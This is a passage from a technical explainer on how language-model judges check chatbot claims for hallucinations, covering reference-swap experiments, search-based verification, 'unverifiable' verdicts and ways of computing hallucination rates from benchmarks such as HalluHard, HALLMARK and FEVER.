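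**The judge's own answer as reference.** To test whether the judges had simply misunderstood the task, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the swapped reference. For example, one question asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state. The dataset's answer was "separationism" and GPT-4o's was "secularism", so "secularism" became the reference. On NQ-Open, the gap almost disappeared. The judges could follow a swapped reference when it agreed with them, so Lee and colleagues attribute the original gap to conflict between the swapped references and the judges' knowledge.

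On these questions, the original reference was the one that contradicted the judge's answer, yet the judges graded about equally well with either reference. So disagreement alone doesn't make a judge ignore a reference. The judge probably also has to be confident in its own answer or find the reference absurd.

Other results support this. Gaps were larger when the swapped-in name belonged to a famous person (such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*) than when it belonged to an obscure one. They were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Random swaps, which often make no sense as answers, did far more damage than plausible ones.

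This is good news for checking recent claims, because a new pope is a plausible answer to "Who is pope?" When FreshQA answers were swapped for plausible alternatives, 11 of the 13 judges lost at most two points of accuracy, while GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 and GPT-4o lost 8.4. The swapped answers were all false, so the experiment did not test true news directly, but it suggests that most judges would accept a reference naming Leo XIV. The old answer may be harder to displace in this case, because Francis was pope for a decade or more in their training data.

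### Better prompts and better judges

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. The table shows the gap in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| "Use only the reference" | 34.1 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 28.4 | 9.2 |
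| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| Majority of several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 39.6 | 1.9 |

The direct instruction told the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and not to overrule it, much like step 2 of the instruction above. The direct instruction reduced every gap, but GPT-4o still lost 34 points on the random SciQ swaps. An instruction to use only the evidence is therefore worth including, but the judge may not always follow it.

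Step-by-step reasoning made most of the random-swap results worse. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which it turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. In the Mowgli example, the judge wrote that the reference was wrong and the correct answer was Shere Khan, then marked an answer incorrect even though it matched the reference. Reasoning gave the judge an opportunity to recall the true answer and grade against that instead.

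With plausible swaps, however, reasoning helped on all four datasets and cut the FreshQA gap from 8.4 points to 2.1. Those swaps are the better guide to recent news, so a hallucination check need not avoid step-by-step reasoning.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that greater model capacity does not solve the problem. Their results support this for model size among models that answer without a reasoning phase. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 30.4 with 32 billion and 24.2 with 72 billion. For Llama-3.1, the gap fell only from 30.8 points with 8 billion parameters to 27.6 with 70 billion.

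But the conclusion doesn't fit the best judges tested. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap, while GPT-4o lost up to 48.7. Training a model to reason also helped a great deal, unlike telling GPT-4o to reason. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ without reasoning training and 13.8 with it. The 4B Qwen reasoning model did much worse than the 30B one, losing 40.0 points.

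The comparison can't separate the effects of size, reasoning and other training, particularly because OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's size. But it shows that choosing a different judge can help much more than rewording the prompt. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models may follow references at least as well, but a cheap older judge could still have GPT-4o's problem.

A judge that rejects a reference naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is right about *The Jungle Book*, and in some uses a person might want the judge to question a bad reference. But if the judge does this without saying so, a verdict of "incorrect" looks the same whether the judge has caught an error in the reference or rejected a true fact it has never seen. The judge should therefore follow the reference and report its doubts separately.

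### When the record leaves something out

Shah and colleagues found judges that followed supplied evidence too closely. Their judges checked whether an answer cited an internet standard that was still in force on a given date. For example, a standard on using a newer address system in mobile networks appeared in July 2011, and another with the same title replaced it a month later. The researchers chose 48 such replacements and gave each judge the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, after removing sentences stating that one had replaced the other.

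The judges also received a line from a record showing whether the cited standard was still in force. When the record was correct, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record. The record now listed these 24 outdated standards as "in force", although the two documents still gave the judge good reason to suspect that each had been replaced. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

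| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Same line as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it. Gemini's catches fell from 23 to one, and most of the missed answers passed without objection. A second random selection of deleted replacements gave similar results, but half of its cases were also in the first.

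A majority vote among Gemini, Gemma and GPT-5.5 would have caught at most one of the 24, because Gemma caught none and Gemini caught one. Judges from different developers can make the same mistake when they all read the same incomplete record.

"No replacement recorded" was true, but the judges wrongly treated it as evidence that no replacement existed. A briefing for the teacher's conversation could mislead a judge in the same way. If it lists important Vatican events of 2025 but omits *Dilexi te*, the judge may reject claim 20, and if it omits Francis's death, the judge may accept that he is still pope.

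When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had missed after seeing the record, but the false alarms also returned. Shah and colleagues had included 48 answers citing older standards that a newer document had updated without replacing. With the documents alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly said that 8 of these standards had been replaced, and Gemini wrongly said the same of 6. Adding the record reduced both numbers to zero, and adding the warning brought them back to 8 and 6. The judges seem to have gone back to relying on the documents instead of weighing them against the record.

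Trusting an official-looking record is also reasonable if nothing suggests that it has gaps. It's unclear from the results whether the judges missed the conflict or noticed it and sided with the record. To investigate, Shah and colleagues later let judges report that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. A separate field for conflicts, as in step 5 of the instruction, can therefore reveal a problem that doesn't appear in the verdict, but only with some judges.

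These judges deferred to the supplied text, while most judges in the swapped-reference experiment resisted it. The models and tasks differ, so any explanation is tentative. Judges may have a strong memory of who Mowgli's enemy was but a weak one of which internet standard replaced which. These judges could also get a quick answer from the record, whereas finding the replacement meant comparing two abstracts.

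In the first, smaller study, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations when given the documents. But it also flagged 43 of 48 correct answers that cited the same standards for an earlier date, when they were still in force. It was flagging old documents without comparing dates.

Adding two worked examples to the prompt, including one of a correct answer that the judge should pass, reduced those 43 false alarms to 5. Based on the published scores, Qwen still caught about 43 of the outdated citations. Telling Qwen to check for a replacement first helped much less. Worked examples did little for GPT-4o with swapped references, perhaps because it overrode the reference even though the task was already clear, whereas the examples showed Qwen how to use the date. Each result comes from a single judge, but someone checking dated claims could still include an example of an older statement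 that was true on the date in question.

Judges should also name the reason for each objection. When given both documents, Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the current standard, and Claude and Gemma each objected to 19. None of the objections was about the standard being out of date. Shah and colleagues suspect the judges objected because the question used the old document's title. Counting every objection as a hallucination would have falsely flagged about two in five of these correct answers.

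### The cost of relying only on the evidence

Even a judge that follows its instructions perfectly can't assess claims that its evidence doesn't cover. Suppose the judge in the teacher's conversation receives only the chatbot's search results, which cover claims 15 to 20. It marks all six as supported and no longer wrongly flags claims about Leo. The other 14 claims came from the chatbot's memory, and no document mentions them. Twelve of them are true, including that Francis was born in Buenos Aires.

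If the check treats every claim missing from the documents as a hallucination, the measured hallucination rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, although only two claims are false. Some tests do this deliberately. For example, HalluDetect's annotators marked correct phone numbers as hallucinations because the legal documents didn't contain them. If the judge instead marks the 14 claims as unverifiable, it doesn't label any true claim a hallucination, but it reaches a verdict on only 30% of the claims and finds neither of the false ones.

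Strict grounding suits a chatbot that must answer only from supplied documents. If such a chatbot gives legal help and adds a deadline from memory, it has broken its rules even if the deadline is right. The same standard penalises a general chatbot for using ordinary knowledge that nobody expected it to look up.

The safest way to cover the remaining claims is to give the judge more evidence, such as a reference work on the papacy that a person supplies or the judge finds by searching. An option that takes less work is to let the judge use its memory to pass a claim, but never to flag one, and only for facts that can't change. The judge could pass a claim about Francis's birthplace this way, but not "Francis is the pope", because a judge with old training data would accept that long after his death. The judge should label these verdicts as coming from memory so that readers can count them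 separately.

In the teacher's conversation, the judge could then pass claims 1 to 9 from memory and claims 15 to 20 from the search results. That leaves five claims to look up. Three concern the rules for electing a pope, which a pope can change. The other two are the false claims about *Laudato si'* and Vatican City's independence. This assumes the judge's memory of those dates is correct. If it makes the chatbot's mistake about *Laudato si'*, it will pass claim 10 without looking it up.

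## Letting the judge search for evidence

Five of the teacher's 20 claims still have no evidence because nobody supplied a document that covers them. A judge with a search tool can look for one.

Search helps a judge catch many errors that it would miss if it relied on memory. It can also raise the false alarm rate, mainly because judges tend to treat a claim as false when they can't find evidence for it.

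### From a claim to a verdict

Claim 10 states that *Laudato si'* was Pope Francis's first encyclical. A judge with search could check it as follows.

1. **Write a query.** A query that repeats the claim is likely to return pages with the same wording. "Encyclicals of Pope Francis with dates" leaves room for a different answer.
2. **Choose pages.** The search engine returns titles, addresses and snippets, which are the short extracts under each result. The judge picks the most promising pages, such as the Vatican's own list.
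3. **Fetch the full text.** This includes PDF files, which many simple tools can't open.
4. **Filter.** Software keeps the passages closest to the claim, because a long document would bury them.
5. **Read and compare.** The Vatican's list dates *Lumen fidei* to 2013 and *Laudato si'* to 2015, so it contradicts the claim.
6. **Stop or search again.** If the passages settle the claim, the judge gives its verdict. Otherwise it writes a new query, up to a fixed limit, and then answers "unverifiable".

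Snippets alone could mislead the judge here. Benedict XVI drafted most of *Lumen fidei*, so many articles call *Laudato si'* the first encyclical Francis wrote entirely himself. A snippet that breaks off after "first encyclical" would seem to support the false claim that *Laudato si'* was his first.

SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues published in 2024, uses a model to search for evidence on each claim. As Fan and colleagues describe it, the model writes a query, looks at the results and writes another. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. The search service returns only snippets, so SAFE can reject a true claim whose evidence is deep in a page. In one example, it rejected a claim about a physics review because the snippets showed only the general topic, although the full text covered the point.

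Similarly, chatbots with search often answer from snippets without opening the pages, according to *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), so they may repeat a misleading snippet.

### Checking citations against the full text

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, a test of chatbots in longer conversations, around a judge that reads the sources. The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The chatbot has to cite a source for its factual statements.

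The judge checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports what the chatbot wrote. A failure on either point makes the claim a hallucination. For example, one chatbot cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and wrote that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time. A judge that only confirmed the paper's existence would have passed the claim.

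The judge runs up to five rounds of search per claim and stops early once it has enough evidence. Each round returns five results, and the judge typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF from them. Software then selects about 1,500 words of relevant text. If that text doesn't settle the claim, a model with its own web search takes over. A separate field records technical failures, such as a page that won't load, so that they don't count as hallucinations.

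For programming answers, the judge reads the whole reply instead of single claims, because a chatbot may define a function itself and use it a few lines later. A web search for that function would find nothing.

To test the judge, two postgraduates spent about 10 hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The table shows how often each automatic judge matched the verdicts they agreed on. The second judge is an OpenAI model with web search.

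| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One human with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| OpenAI model with humans | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with humans | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| HalluHard judge with humans | 97.0% | 87.9% |

The HalluHard judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. Its three-point lead on the harder question is only about four claims, so another sample could reverse the order. Having full texts explains only part of its lead over SAFE. In about half of the cases where it was right and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little text. In the others, the two judges differed in how strictly they read the wording.

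In a second check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of those about the source and 86% of those about its content. The reviewer could see the judge's verdicts, which may have raised both figures.

The judge wrongly rejected some real sources. It rejected one article because the citation ended on page 644 instead of 645, and a US appeals court decision because the search results didn't confirm the page numbers. Its instructions required it to answer "no" whenever it couldn't match every detail, so a failed search counted against the chatbot.

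The main results are for models from late 2025. Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell from 60.0% without web search to 30.2% with it. The rate for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. Search largely stopped the models from inventing sources but was less effective at stopping them from misreporting real ones, as the figures for research questions show.

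| Chatbot | Claims with a faulty citation | Claims the source doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Fan and colleagues attribute part of the remaining problem to PDFs, which the chatbots couldn't open from search results. Search also made some rates slightly worse. For example, Opus's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

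These rates count a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so they don't measure how many statements were false. They also depend on which questions are asked. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% without web search on LongFact, a test about well-documented topics. That figure comes from the system card, a report OpenAI published with GPT-5.

The agreement figures also don't measure how the judge, GPT-5-mini, handles information newer than its training data, which runs up to May 2024. Fan and colleagues wrote the research questions from papers published up to 2023 and the medical questions from guidelines issued before 2023.

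### More verdicts and more false alarms

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) compared the same judge with and without search. They prompted GPT-4o to write news reports containing errors, such as the wrong day for a tennis final. They then split 47 reports by hand into 697 claims, of which 165 were true. GPT-4o judged each claim twice, once from memory and once with up to five search snippets.

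| Verdict | True claims, memory | True claims, search | False claims, memory | False claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 143 | 112 | 206 | 381 |
| Wrong | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
| None | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

Search cut the share of claims without a verdict from 45% to 16% but raised the share of wrong verdicts from 4.7% to 13%. With search, the judge detected 72% of false claims, up from 39%, but it also raised six times as many false alarms on true claims and left more of them without a verdict.

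The overall results look good mainly because three-quarters of the claims were false. Most conversations have a much smaller share of false claims, so the next table applies the same rates to 100 claims, 90 true and 10 false.

| | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| True claims flagged | 2.2 | 13.1 |
| False claims flagged | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| Precision | 64% | 35% |
| Measured hallucination rate | 6% | 20% |

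The real hallucination rate is 10%. The judge without search reports too few hallucinations, and the one with search reports twice as many as there are.

Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts with search to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. Searches returned nothing for 114 claims in all, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. The prompt introduced "related search snippets" and then showed an empty list, which the researchers suspect encouraged GPT-4o to guess "false". Software can prevent this by recording "unverifiable" whenever a search returns nothing.

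GPT-4o saw only snippets, so a current judge that opens pages should do better. But newer judges also mistake a failed search for evidence.

### When one database has no record

In one HALLMARK experiment, Kim and colleagues let judges make up to five lookups for each citation. They used the older collection, mostly papers from 2021 to 2023, so the result doesn't depend on new facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1%. GPT-5.1's detection rate rose from 84% to 97–98%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 47–48%. The lookups made each check two to four times as expensive.

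Kim and colleagues blame the judges' tendency to flag a paper as soon as one database had no record of it. The databases CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv each cover only part of the literature, so a real paper is often missing from at least one.

To test this explanation, the researchers removed the language model. They searched the three databases for every title and applied fixed rules to the results.

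| Flag the citation when | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Fewer than half have it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The same lookups gave a false alarm rate of 73% or 5%, depending only on the rule for flagging a citation. The strictest rule missed three-quarters of the false citations because many of them describe a real paper with one detail wrong, so the title still matches. The solution is to flag a citation when every source lacks it or when any source conflicts with it, such as by listing different authors. The researchers' own lookup tool, bibtex-updater, works this way and detected 82.0% of false citations with a false alarm rate of 5.1%.

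In the teacher's conversation, the judge has reason to flag claim 20 if a Vatican page gives the exhortation a different title, but not if a news site merely doesn't mention *Dilexi te*. Even finding no mention of an event in any source is weaker evidence against it than finding no record of a journal article, because no database is meant to list every event. This evidence is weakest for recent events, and Kim and colleagues note that even databases of papers lag behind. A judge that finds nothing about last week's news should therefore answer "unverifiable", however many sites it searched.

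Software also has to distinguish an empty result from a failed search. During the HALLMARK tests, the database Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key. A judge that treats such an error as "no record found" will flag real papers as hallucinated.

*LLMpedia* (2026) describes a safeguard against marking a claim "refuted" just because the evidence doesn't mention it. The judge's prompt includes the rule that missing evidence doesn't refute a claim, along with three worked examples. Software then scans the judge's explanations and changes a "refuted" verdict to "insufficient" if it rests on a phrase such as "does not mention". The software changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts, so the judge occasionally broke the rule.

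### Sending only the hard cases to a model

Kim and colleagues also tested a two-stage cascade. First, bibtex-updater checks every citation and settles the clear cases. It then passes the uncertain ones to a language model, which can make up to five lookups. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the cascade reached a detection rate of 0.990 and a false alarm rate of 0.037.

The researchers call these figures an upper bound because they developed the tool and the test together, so the tool may suit these errors unusually well. Sonnet also seems to have contributed little. The tool settled 882 of the 1,119 citations and sent the other 237 to Sonnet, which flagged 151, accepted two and left 84 undecided. Undecided citations were scored as flagged, so flagging all 237 without consulting Sonnet would have changed only two results.

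The cascade's low false alarm rate therefore comes mostly from the lookup tool. Where a reliable record exists, a hallucination check can likewise use software to settle exact matches before using a model judge. It should mark undecided claims as unverifiable instead of flagging them as hallucinations.

Lookups can also reduce false alarms. Giving GPT-5.1 the lookup tool cut its false alarm rate from 28.5% to 4.5% and raised its detection rate from 84.6% to 97.5% on 341 citations that ChatGPT had written for literature reviews on 42 topics. These rates exclude 22 citations that GPT-5.1 left undecided. The real citations were all journal articles that the databases cover well, so the tool could usually confirm them.

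### Making sure the judge searches

Searching for every claim costs money, so some designs let the judge decide when to search. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the judge first assesses an answer from memory and searches only if it is uncertain. This saves searches on familiar facts, but a judge with outdated knowledge can be confident and wrong. GPT-5.1, for instance, was so rarely uncertain about HALLMARK's newer papers that it would hardly ever have searched.

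In *BLINDTOCHANGE*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested whether chatbots look for changes the user hasn't mentioned. They collected deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the training cutoffs of the eight models they tested, and wrote two questions for each event. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026. One question asked whether he was alive, and the other asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book. A model failed the second question if it recommended him.

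Models usually found a death when asked about it directly, but many recommended the dead person when the question didn't mention it. With the developers' own search tools, median accuracy was 40.5 percentage points lower on the indirect questions at low reasoning effort and 27.5 points lower at high effort. The drops were smaller for departures from office, at 18.7 and 15.0 points, perhaps because models treat officeholders as likely to change.

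The researchers also ran every model with the same search tool so that they could read the models' queries. The prompt gave the date and the model's knowledge cutoff, and told the model to search before answering anything time-sensitive. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths and 26.5% of the indirect ones. It ran no search for 68% of the indirect questions. When it searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time. GPT-5.4 at high effort was right on 94.5% of the indirect questions, so a model with this tool can answer most of them.

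Phukan and colleagues kept only questions for which the model, without search, had recommended the person in all three attempts. The failure rates therefore apply to cases likely to go wrong, not to ordinary requests. They also tested chatbots giving recommendations, whereas a judge checking a specific claim has a clearer reason to search.

A claim can still depend on an unstated fact that needs checking. For example, "Tony Hoare would be a good choice for the foreword" assumes that he is alive. An extractor can write out that assumption as a separate claim with a date, so the judge can check it directly. The software should then require a search for anything that could have changed since the judge's cutoff, no matter how confident the judge is.

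### Outdated and false pages

A judge that searches can still find false information. When Full Fact tested chatbots, it asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

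A published correction didn't always help. All the models that had accepted the fake Ryanair picture changed their answers after Full Fact published its article. But two Gemini models still called an AI-generated picture of Earth real after Full Fact debunked it. Grok corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said its consumer website debunked the same claims in a later test. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and to prompts that linked to social media posts instead of including the pictures. These are fair objections to a test of what the public sees, but they matter less for hallucination checks, which usually run through the same developer channels and often use older, cheaper models.

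Other pages were correct when written but are now outdated. A 2024 article that names Francis as pope, for example, is useless for checking claim 16. To catch such pages, *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) asks a model whether a page supports an earlier answer about the same changing fact. It also tells the model that an old date in a web address doesn't make the page outdated, because the publisher may have updated the text.

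### Dating, choosing and saving the evidence

The judge should compare the date of each page with the date the claim refers to. Claim 16 is about 20 November 2025, so a page from March 2025 that names Francis as pope doesn't contradict it. If someone reran the check years later, a page naming a later pope wouldn't contradict it either. Early reports of an event are often wrong, so for claims about breaking news it is worth repeating the search after a few days.

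When sources disagree, the judge should prefer the one that keeps the original record, such as the Vatican for the title of an encyclical or a court for its own ruling. HalluHard's instructions for legal claims likewise put official court websites first and use reputable legal databases for confirmation. But official sources aren't enough for every question, since a company's website can establish when a product went on sale but not whether it is safe. Ten articles that repeat one news agency's report count as one source, and a judge that finds only the page the chatbot cited has no independent confirmation.

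The software should save each query, the results, the address and text of every page the judge used, and the time of the search, because these are difficult to reconstruct later. To tell dead links from invented ones, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) first tests whether an address works and, if the server reports that the page doesn't exist, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The archive doesn't cover the whole web, so a missing copy doesn't always prove that a chatbot invented the link.

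Saved pages also let every judge on a panel read the same text. If someone later reruns the check on those pages with a newer judge, any change in the hallucination rate comes from the judge, not from different search results.

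## Marking claims as unverifiable and computing the score

A judge that finds nothing about *Dilexi te* should mark claim 20 unverifiable. If it called the title a hallucination, readers of the score couldn't distinguish that verdict from one based on a Vatican page that gives a different title. Someone then has to decide how the score should treat claims that are neither supported nor contradicted.

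### The "not enough info" label

The three verdicts follow the scheme in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), in which people checked 185,445 short claims against the opening sections of Wikipedia articles and marked each one "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". The third label was for claims that were too general or too specific for anything in Wikipedia to support or refute.

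One claim was "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, but a person can hold two citizenships, so Thorne and colleagues wanted the label "not enough info" unless the checker found something more explicit, such as a sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship. They also avoided the words "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is only one possible source. Similarly, a page saying that Francis published *Laudato si'* in 2015 doesn't contradict claim 10, that it was his first encyclical, but a page listing an earlier one does.

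"Not enough info" can also mean that the checker stopped looking. The ordinary checkers were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. Experts without a time limit searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on a sample of the claims, and the ordinary checkers had found only 72% of that evidence. The missing evidence rarely changed the label, since one good sentence is usually enough, and Thorne and colleagues found only four wrong labels among 227 claims they reviewed. Still, a judge with more time or better search may settle a claim that another judge left open.

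A page on the right subject that doesn't settle the claim is harder for a judge than an irrelevant page. An early FEVER system learned "not enough info" from random Wikipedia sentences, and then tended to treat any related text as support or refutation. Current judges' instructions explain the distinction. The prompt in *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) reserves "unverifiable" for evidence that doesn't address the claim or is "only tangentially related", and instructs the judge to return "refuted" if the evidence contradicts any part of the claim. If the evidence supports one part and doesn't address the rest, the judge should mark the claim unverifiable, or the extractor should split it.

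### What happens when silence counts as an error

Later work sometimes dropped the distinction between refuted and unverifiable claims. *TRUE* (2022), which combined several test sets to compare automatic checkers, merged FEVER's "refuted" and "not enough info" claims into one class, "inconsistent". Scores on that version therefore don't measure whether a checker can tell the two apart.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the distinction matters. Three small models answered 300 general-knowledge questions each, and a person labelled 499 of the 900 answers correct and 401 hallucinated. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and mostly agreed. Seven judges then compared the answers with short reference answers under two prompts. The first prompt asked, in effect, whether the reference supported everything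 in the answer. The second told judges to count a detail missing from the reference as a hallucination only if it was false. The table combines the results of four of the judges.

| Judge | Correct answers wrongly flagged (of 499), first → second prompt | Hallucinated answers missed (of 401), first → second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
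| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the correct answers, mostly because they contained more information than the reference. With the second, it flagged 15%. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, giving the first prompt the second prompt's layout made no detectable difference, so the improvement came from the definition of a hallucination. Claude's results changed least, apparently because it had already treated the first prompt as a question about errors. Llama-3-8B became too lenient and passed 65% of the hallucinated answers.

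These judges had only two verdicts. Short references rarely cover the details an answer adds, so the judges presumably decided from memory whether those details were true. That can work for trivia, but a judge has no memory of last month's exhortation, so it needs the third verdict, unverifiable.

Some tests deliberately count unverifiable claims as hallucinations. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), annotators of picture descriptions mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination when the photo shows an ordinary tropical beach. This is reasonable because the model's task is to describe the picture, and the picture is the only evidence. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), annotators had verified answers to compare with. It counts an unsupported claim presented as fact as a hallucination, but treats a wrong answer given with hesitation as an ordinary error.

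The convention is riskier with open web search, because failing to find support is good evidence against a claim only when the searched documents ought to contain it. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) categorizes claims that trustworthy sources don't support as "unverifiability hallucination". One of its measures, VeriScore, searched only documents from the past year, so an old fact that nobody had written about lately could count as a hallucination.

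### Four numbers from three verdicts

Let S, C and U be the numbers of supported, contradicted and unverifiable claims, and N the total. Four numbers describe the result.

| Number | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted rate | C ÷ N | The share of all claims that the evidence shows to be wrong |
| Rate among decided claims | C ÷ (S + C) | How often a claim turns out wrong when the evidence settles it |
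| Upper bound | (C + U) ÷ N | What the rate would be if every unverifiable claim were false |
| Coverage | (S + C) ÷ N | The share of claims that the check settled |

The teacher's conversation has 20 claims, of which 2 are false and 6 are true but newer than the judge's training data. Suppose a judge working from memory gets the older claims right and rejects all six newer ones. A second judge has search results and the Vatican's list of encyclicals, but the page about *Dilexi te* won't load, so it marks claims 19 and 20 as unverifiable.

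| | Judge using memory | Judge with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 12 | 16 |
| Contradicted | 8 | 2 |
| Unverifiable | 0 | 2 |
| Contradicted rate | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% |
| Rate among decided claims | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% | 2 ÷ 18 = 11.1% |
| Upper bound | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |
| Coverage | 20 ÷ 20 = 100% | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |

The chatbot's real hallucination rate is 10%. The first judge reports a rate of 40%, with full coverage and no indication of uncertainty. The second reports a range of 10% to 20%, which includes the real rate.

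The range is reliable only if the judge's other verdicts are right. Its width depends on how many claims the judge marked unverifiable and doesn't measure the judge's mistakes, so the judge using memory gets a range of 40% to 40%. If the second judge had wrongly marked both false claims as supported, it would have reported a range of 0% to 10%, with the real rate at the top.

The contradicted rate is the number to quote for errors the check has established. It matched the real rate here only because both unverifiable claims were true. If the Vatican's list had been the missing page, claim 10 would have been unverifiable and the contradicted rate would have been 5%. The upper bound suits decisions in which an undetected error could do serious harm, such as whether to let a chatbot give dosage advice without review. The rate among decided claims estimates the real rate if unverifiable claims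 are false about as often as the others. That is a large assumption, because invented details are hard to verify, which would make unverifiable claims false more often than average, but true reports from yesterday are hard to verify too. The person running the check can use coverage to decide whether to look for more evidence before reading the other three numbers.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) sorted 85,022 claims into 77,293 supported, 5,540 hallucinated and 2,189 unverifiable. If "hallucinated" there means contradicted, the same formulas give a contradicted rate of 6.5%, a rate among decided claims of 6.7%, an upper bound of 9.1% and coverage of 97.4%. The first two rates are close because coverage is high.

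A second search can narrow the range. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), the judge first compared each claim with the patient's case, the answer options and a human expert's explanation. It then checked every unresolved claim against 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and reference articles. A claim counted as a hallucination only if one of these sources contradicted it.

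That work also calculates a rate for each answer and then averages the rates, which can give a different result from pooling all the claims. Suppose one conversation has 2 contradicted claims out of 20 and another has 2 out of 5. The pooled rate is 4 ÷ 25 = 16%, while the average of 10% and 40% is 25%. The pooled rate is the chance that a randomly chosen claim is contradicted, whereas the average gives every conversation equal weight, however many claims it contains.

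### AgenticFinBench

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, built a large test around the rule that a claim is false only if evidence conflicts with it. They took 230 questions from real requests to financial chatbots, such as what a particular fund invests in, and put each one to 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The questions had no reference answers. A DeepSeek model split the 4,140 answers into claims, and another DeepSeek model, the auditor, checked each claim in two stages.

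1. **Provenance.** The auditor looks for the claim in the trace, which is the saved record of everything the chatbot's tools returned. A claim is "grounded" if the trace supports all of it. A calculation counts if its inputs are in the trace, but the chatbot's own reasoning does not.
2. **Verification.** The auditor decides whether the claim is true, searching outside the trace where necessary. It marks the claim "verified", "refuted" or "unverified", which correspond to supported, contradicted and unverifiable.

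The two stages lead to four outcomes.

| Outcome | In the trace? | Outside evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any result | Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970 |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | Verified | The cost of capital includes lenders' interest and investors' required returns |
| Unverified | No | Unverified | Core property yields 5–5.5% when interest rates are high |
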